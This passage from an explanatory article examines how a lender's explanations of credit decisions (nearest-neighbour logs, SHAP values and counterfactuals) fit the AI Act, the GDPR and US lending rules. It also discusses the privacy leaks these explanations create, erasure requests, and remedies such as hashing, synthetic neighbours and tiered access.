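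For the boosted model, the attribution gives the reason directly, because only years in the job counted against the applicant. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may use all applicants, or those who only just passed, as the baseline for comparison. The lender's model passes only B and F, and with either baseline the reason is length of employment. The commentary doesn't suggest comparing the applicant with people who defaulted, the baseline that hid the reason for refusal.

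| Rule | List of neighbours | Feature reasons and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | More than enough | Enough if the lender also logs the input and model version |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably not enough | Probably enough |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Not enough, and contains other people's data | Probably enough |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Not a reason | Enough if they are the real principal reasons |

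The neighbour log is still useful as evidence. The Austrian case arose partly because what the company told the woman didn't match what had happened, and a log is a good way to detect such a mismatch.

### Neighbours are other people's records

Suppose somebody who knows D's income and years in the job, such as a former spouse, submits an application with the same details (income 1, 5 years in the job). If the lender sends them the neighbour log, its first line will show a past applicant at distance 0 who defaulted. They learn that D had a loan and didn't repay it, even if the log contains no names.

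Finding out whether somebody's record is in the training data is called membership inference. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested how easily explanations by example allow it. Their explanations came from influence functions, which pick the training cases whose removal would most change the model's error on the case in question. They trained simple models (logistic regression) on about 2,000 cases at a time, asked for an explanation of each training case, and checked whether that case appeared in its own explanation:

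| Data | 1 case shown | 5 cases shown | 10 cases shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Photos of dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Adult incomes | 10% | 21% | 28% |

These successes are certain because the attacker sees the record itself. k-NN would do worse than any figure in the table, because a stored case is always at distance 0 from itself. Unless some training cases are identical, the log would reveal 100% of them even if it listed only one neighbour.

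Unusual people were often more exposed. Children under 10 made up 0.2% of the hospital data, and 61% of them appeared as the most influential case for their own prediction, compared with 33% of all patients. But in the income data, Black people were revealed slightly less often than average. With k-NN, everyone is equally exposed to someone who already knows their details. Someone who doesn't know them can most easily find hubs, the cases that appear in many lists of neighbours.

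Shokri and colleagues also tried to recover whole datasets. One method looks for inputs on which the cases already found have no influence, so that new ones must appear in the explanation. It recovered 1,790 of 1,800 photos, but only 4% to 5% of the patients and adults, because the number of features limits how many cases it can find. A second method requests an explanation for each case it has found and collects any new cases that appear there. Most cases never appeared in the explanation of any other case, so this method usually found little more than one connected group, averaging 228 of the 2,000 patients.

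The second method works alarmingly well on the lender's original k-NN model:

1. The new applicant's log shows A, B and C.
2. An application with A's details returns A, B and D.
3. An application with D's details returns D, A and E.

Three applications have exposed five of the six past applicants. F doesn't appear in the list for any of the others, but an attacker could find F by submitting an application with a high income and a long time in the job. Influence functions can leave some training cases permanently hidden, whereas k-NN returns any stored case to someone who queries the right point.

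Leaving out the neighbours' incomes and job histories doesn't protect their privacy if the log still includes distances. Suppose an attacker sends in three applications, at (5,5), (4,1) and (1,1), and the same anonymous code appears at distances 1, 4 and 5. Only (4,5) fits all three distances, so the attacker learns A's income and years in the job. With 20 features, 21 well-chosen applications would generally be enough.

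### Feature reasons can leak too

More recent attacks have concentrated on other kinds of explanation. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Thirteen examined copying a model, nine inferring whether a record was in the training data, and four reconstructing private details, with one study counted twice. The review doesn't include lists of nearest neighbours, perhaps because no sophisticated attack is needed to read records that the lender has already disclosed.

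Some of the attacks in the review use another customer's stolen or intercepted Shapley values. The attacker submits made-up cases to learn how inputs correspond to Shapley values, then works backwards from the customer's values to the customer's inputs. In the lender's two-tree model, Shapley values of −0.125 for years and +0.09375 for income reveal that the customer has no more than 6 years in the job and an income above 3. A model with hundreds of trees could reveal much narrower ranges. A lender should therefore protect a feature attribution as carefully as the application itself, although it exposes the applicant rather than three strangers.

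Counterfactuals make it easier to copy a model, because each one marks a point near the boundary between approval and refusal. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment in which counterfactuals helped to copy boosted trees, among other models. Copying mainly threatens the lender's trade secrets. But if the lender uses real past cases as counterfactuals, as Poché and colleagues describe, it again discloses people's records.

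Feature attributions can also reveal whose records were in the training data. In the main experiments by Shokri and colleagues, attributions based on a neural network's gradients revealed a significant amount of this information, while attacks using LIME attributions did no better than guessing. They didn't test TreeSHAP, and trees have no such gradients, so its risk is harder to judge. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) examines differential privacy as a defence. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the result, and developers usually enforce it by adding random noise during training.

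### When a past applicant asks for erasure

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, for example when the company no longer needs the data. Suppose A repaid the loan years ago and asks the lender to delete everything. A's record is in the data that the k-NN model searches and in the log of every decision that used A as a neighbour.

| What the lender does | An identical new application | The old decision |
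|---|---|---|
| Keeps A everywhere | Approved | Auditor can replay it |
| Deletes A from the live data only | Refused | Auditor can recount the votes |
| Deletes A everywhere | Refused | Log shows one vote each way and the result "repaid" |

Deleting record A everywhere leaves a log that looks wrong. Keeping it everywhere would be hard to justify if the lender no longer needs it to make new decisions. It seems best to delete A from the data used for new decisions but keep it in the log for a limited time. Two identical applicants can then get different answers because a third person exercised the right to have their data deleted, so the lender should record the change of data version to be able to explain the difference.

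The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The AI Act's six-month minimum could eventually be such an obligation, although the act lets data protection law override it. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the outcome. This rule covers the applicant's own file, but it isn't obvious that it also covers the neighbours' files.

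A sensible policy would be to remove A from the live data at once, bar ordinary staff from the archived copy, and delete that copy when the time for challenging the decision runs out. After that, the log could keep "repaid, distance 1" without A's identifier, income or years in the job. An auditor could still count the votes, but could no longer check the distance or show that no closer case existed.

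Avramov and colleagues' cryptographic proofs could fill part of that gap. If the lender made a proof when it took the decision, an auditor could later check the search without seeing the records. The lender would have to make the proof before deleting A.

Hubs make erasure harder, because erasing one person could damage hundreds of logs.

### Ways of hiding the neighbours

The mildest remedy is to replace each neighbour's identifier with a hash, a code computed from it. This doesn't change the vote, so the explanation stays just as faithful, but it gives the neighbours very little protection. If loan numbers have eight digits, anyone who knows the hashing method can compute all 100 million codes and look for a match. A secret key or random codes would prevent this, but a neighbour's income and job history may still identify them. Using the same code for a neighbour in every log also makes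 the distance attack possible, so the lender should use new codes for each disclosure and keep the table that links them to real people.

Averaging the neighbours hides more but distorts the comparison. The average of A, B and C has an income of 5.67 and 5.67 years in the job. Its distance from the new applicant is 0.94, which is closer than any of the three real people, so the letter would make the match look better than it was. Averaging defaulters and non-defaulters separately would be clearer, but C is the only defaulter among the three, so the defaulters' average would be C's own record. Even with a single average of all three, anyone who knew A's and B's details could work out C's.

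Synthetic neighbours are invented cases that resemble the real ones. The lender might show a made-up applicant who had an income of 4, had been in the job for 6 years, and repaid. This harms nobody's privacy unless the invented case is too close to a real one. But the invented case had no vote in the prediction, so the explanation is no longer faithful. The explanation also loses what Nugent and Cunningham saw as the great strength of past cases, which is that they really happened.

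The lender could make the explanation faithful again by letting the invented or averaged cases vote, much as Boström made a forest predict from only the cases shown in the explanation. The decision would then be based on the published list. But the predictions might become less accurate, and the lender would have to measure by how much.

The remaining option is to leave the log intact and limit who sees it:

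| Reader | What they see |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Their own data, the main reasons and a counterfactual |
| Loan officer | The vote and the neighbours' outcomes, with details reduced to broad bands |
| Auditor, regulator or court | The full log, the data version and the means to rerun the search |

This best fits the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, under which other people's data goes to an authority or a court before any of it goes to the applicant. The explanation is just as faithful, but the applicant must rely on someone else to check the neighbours. The lender can make that easier to accept by including in the letter a commitment to the full log entry. The auditor should also check that the reasons in the letter follow from the log, because an accurate log doesn't help an applicant who received a false summary of it.

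Even with tiered access, the auditor's copy could leak and expose every neighbour in it. The lender therefore still has a reason to delete old entries on time.

### The equivalent record for boosted trees

A log for boosted trees can reveal much less about past applicants than one for nearest neighbours, because an auditor can rerun a decision and recompute its path-dependent SHAP values without any past applicant's record. Interventional SHAP values need background cases, which are other people's records unless the lender invents them.

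| Record | What the lender keeps | Whose data it contains |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN, vote only | The input and three voters | The applicant and three past applicants |
| k-NN, full replay | The input and all past loans | The applicant and everyone in the data |
| Boosted trees, replay | The input and the saved trees | The applicant, plus traces of others in the trees |
| Boosted trees, traced to past loans | The above, plus every loan's label and leaves | The applicant and everyone in the data |

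The trees can reveal information about people in the training data. In the lender's first tree, the leaf for people with more than 6 years in the job has a mean residual of +0.5. Everyone's starting score was 0.5, so the average label in that leaf is 1, meaning everyone in it repaid. Somebody who can read the trees and knows that B was in the data and had been in the job for 7 years can infer that B repaid. A leaf containing hundreds of people with mixed outcomes would reveal far less, so the lender should set a minimum leaf size.

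Erasure is also easier with boosted trees in one respect, because the saved trees still reproduce every old decision exactly after the lender deletes A's record. But A's loan still influences the leaf values until somebody refits the trees. Whether A can demand a refit depends partly on whether the trees count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advised in December 2024 that regulators should judge case by case whether a trained model is anonymous. A lender would have a stronger argument for anonymity if every leaf contained many borrowers than if one contained only A.

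Boosted trees lose their privacy advantage if the lender wants to trace their predictions to past loans. Showing an applicant the loans with the largest weights would disclose other people's records, as a neighbour log does, and would show only part of the basis for the decision, because nearly every past loan gets some weight.
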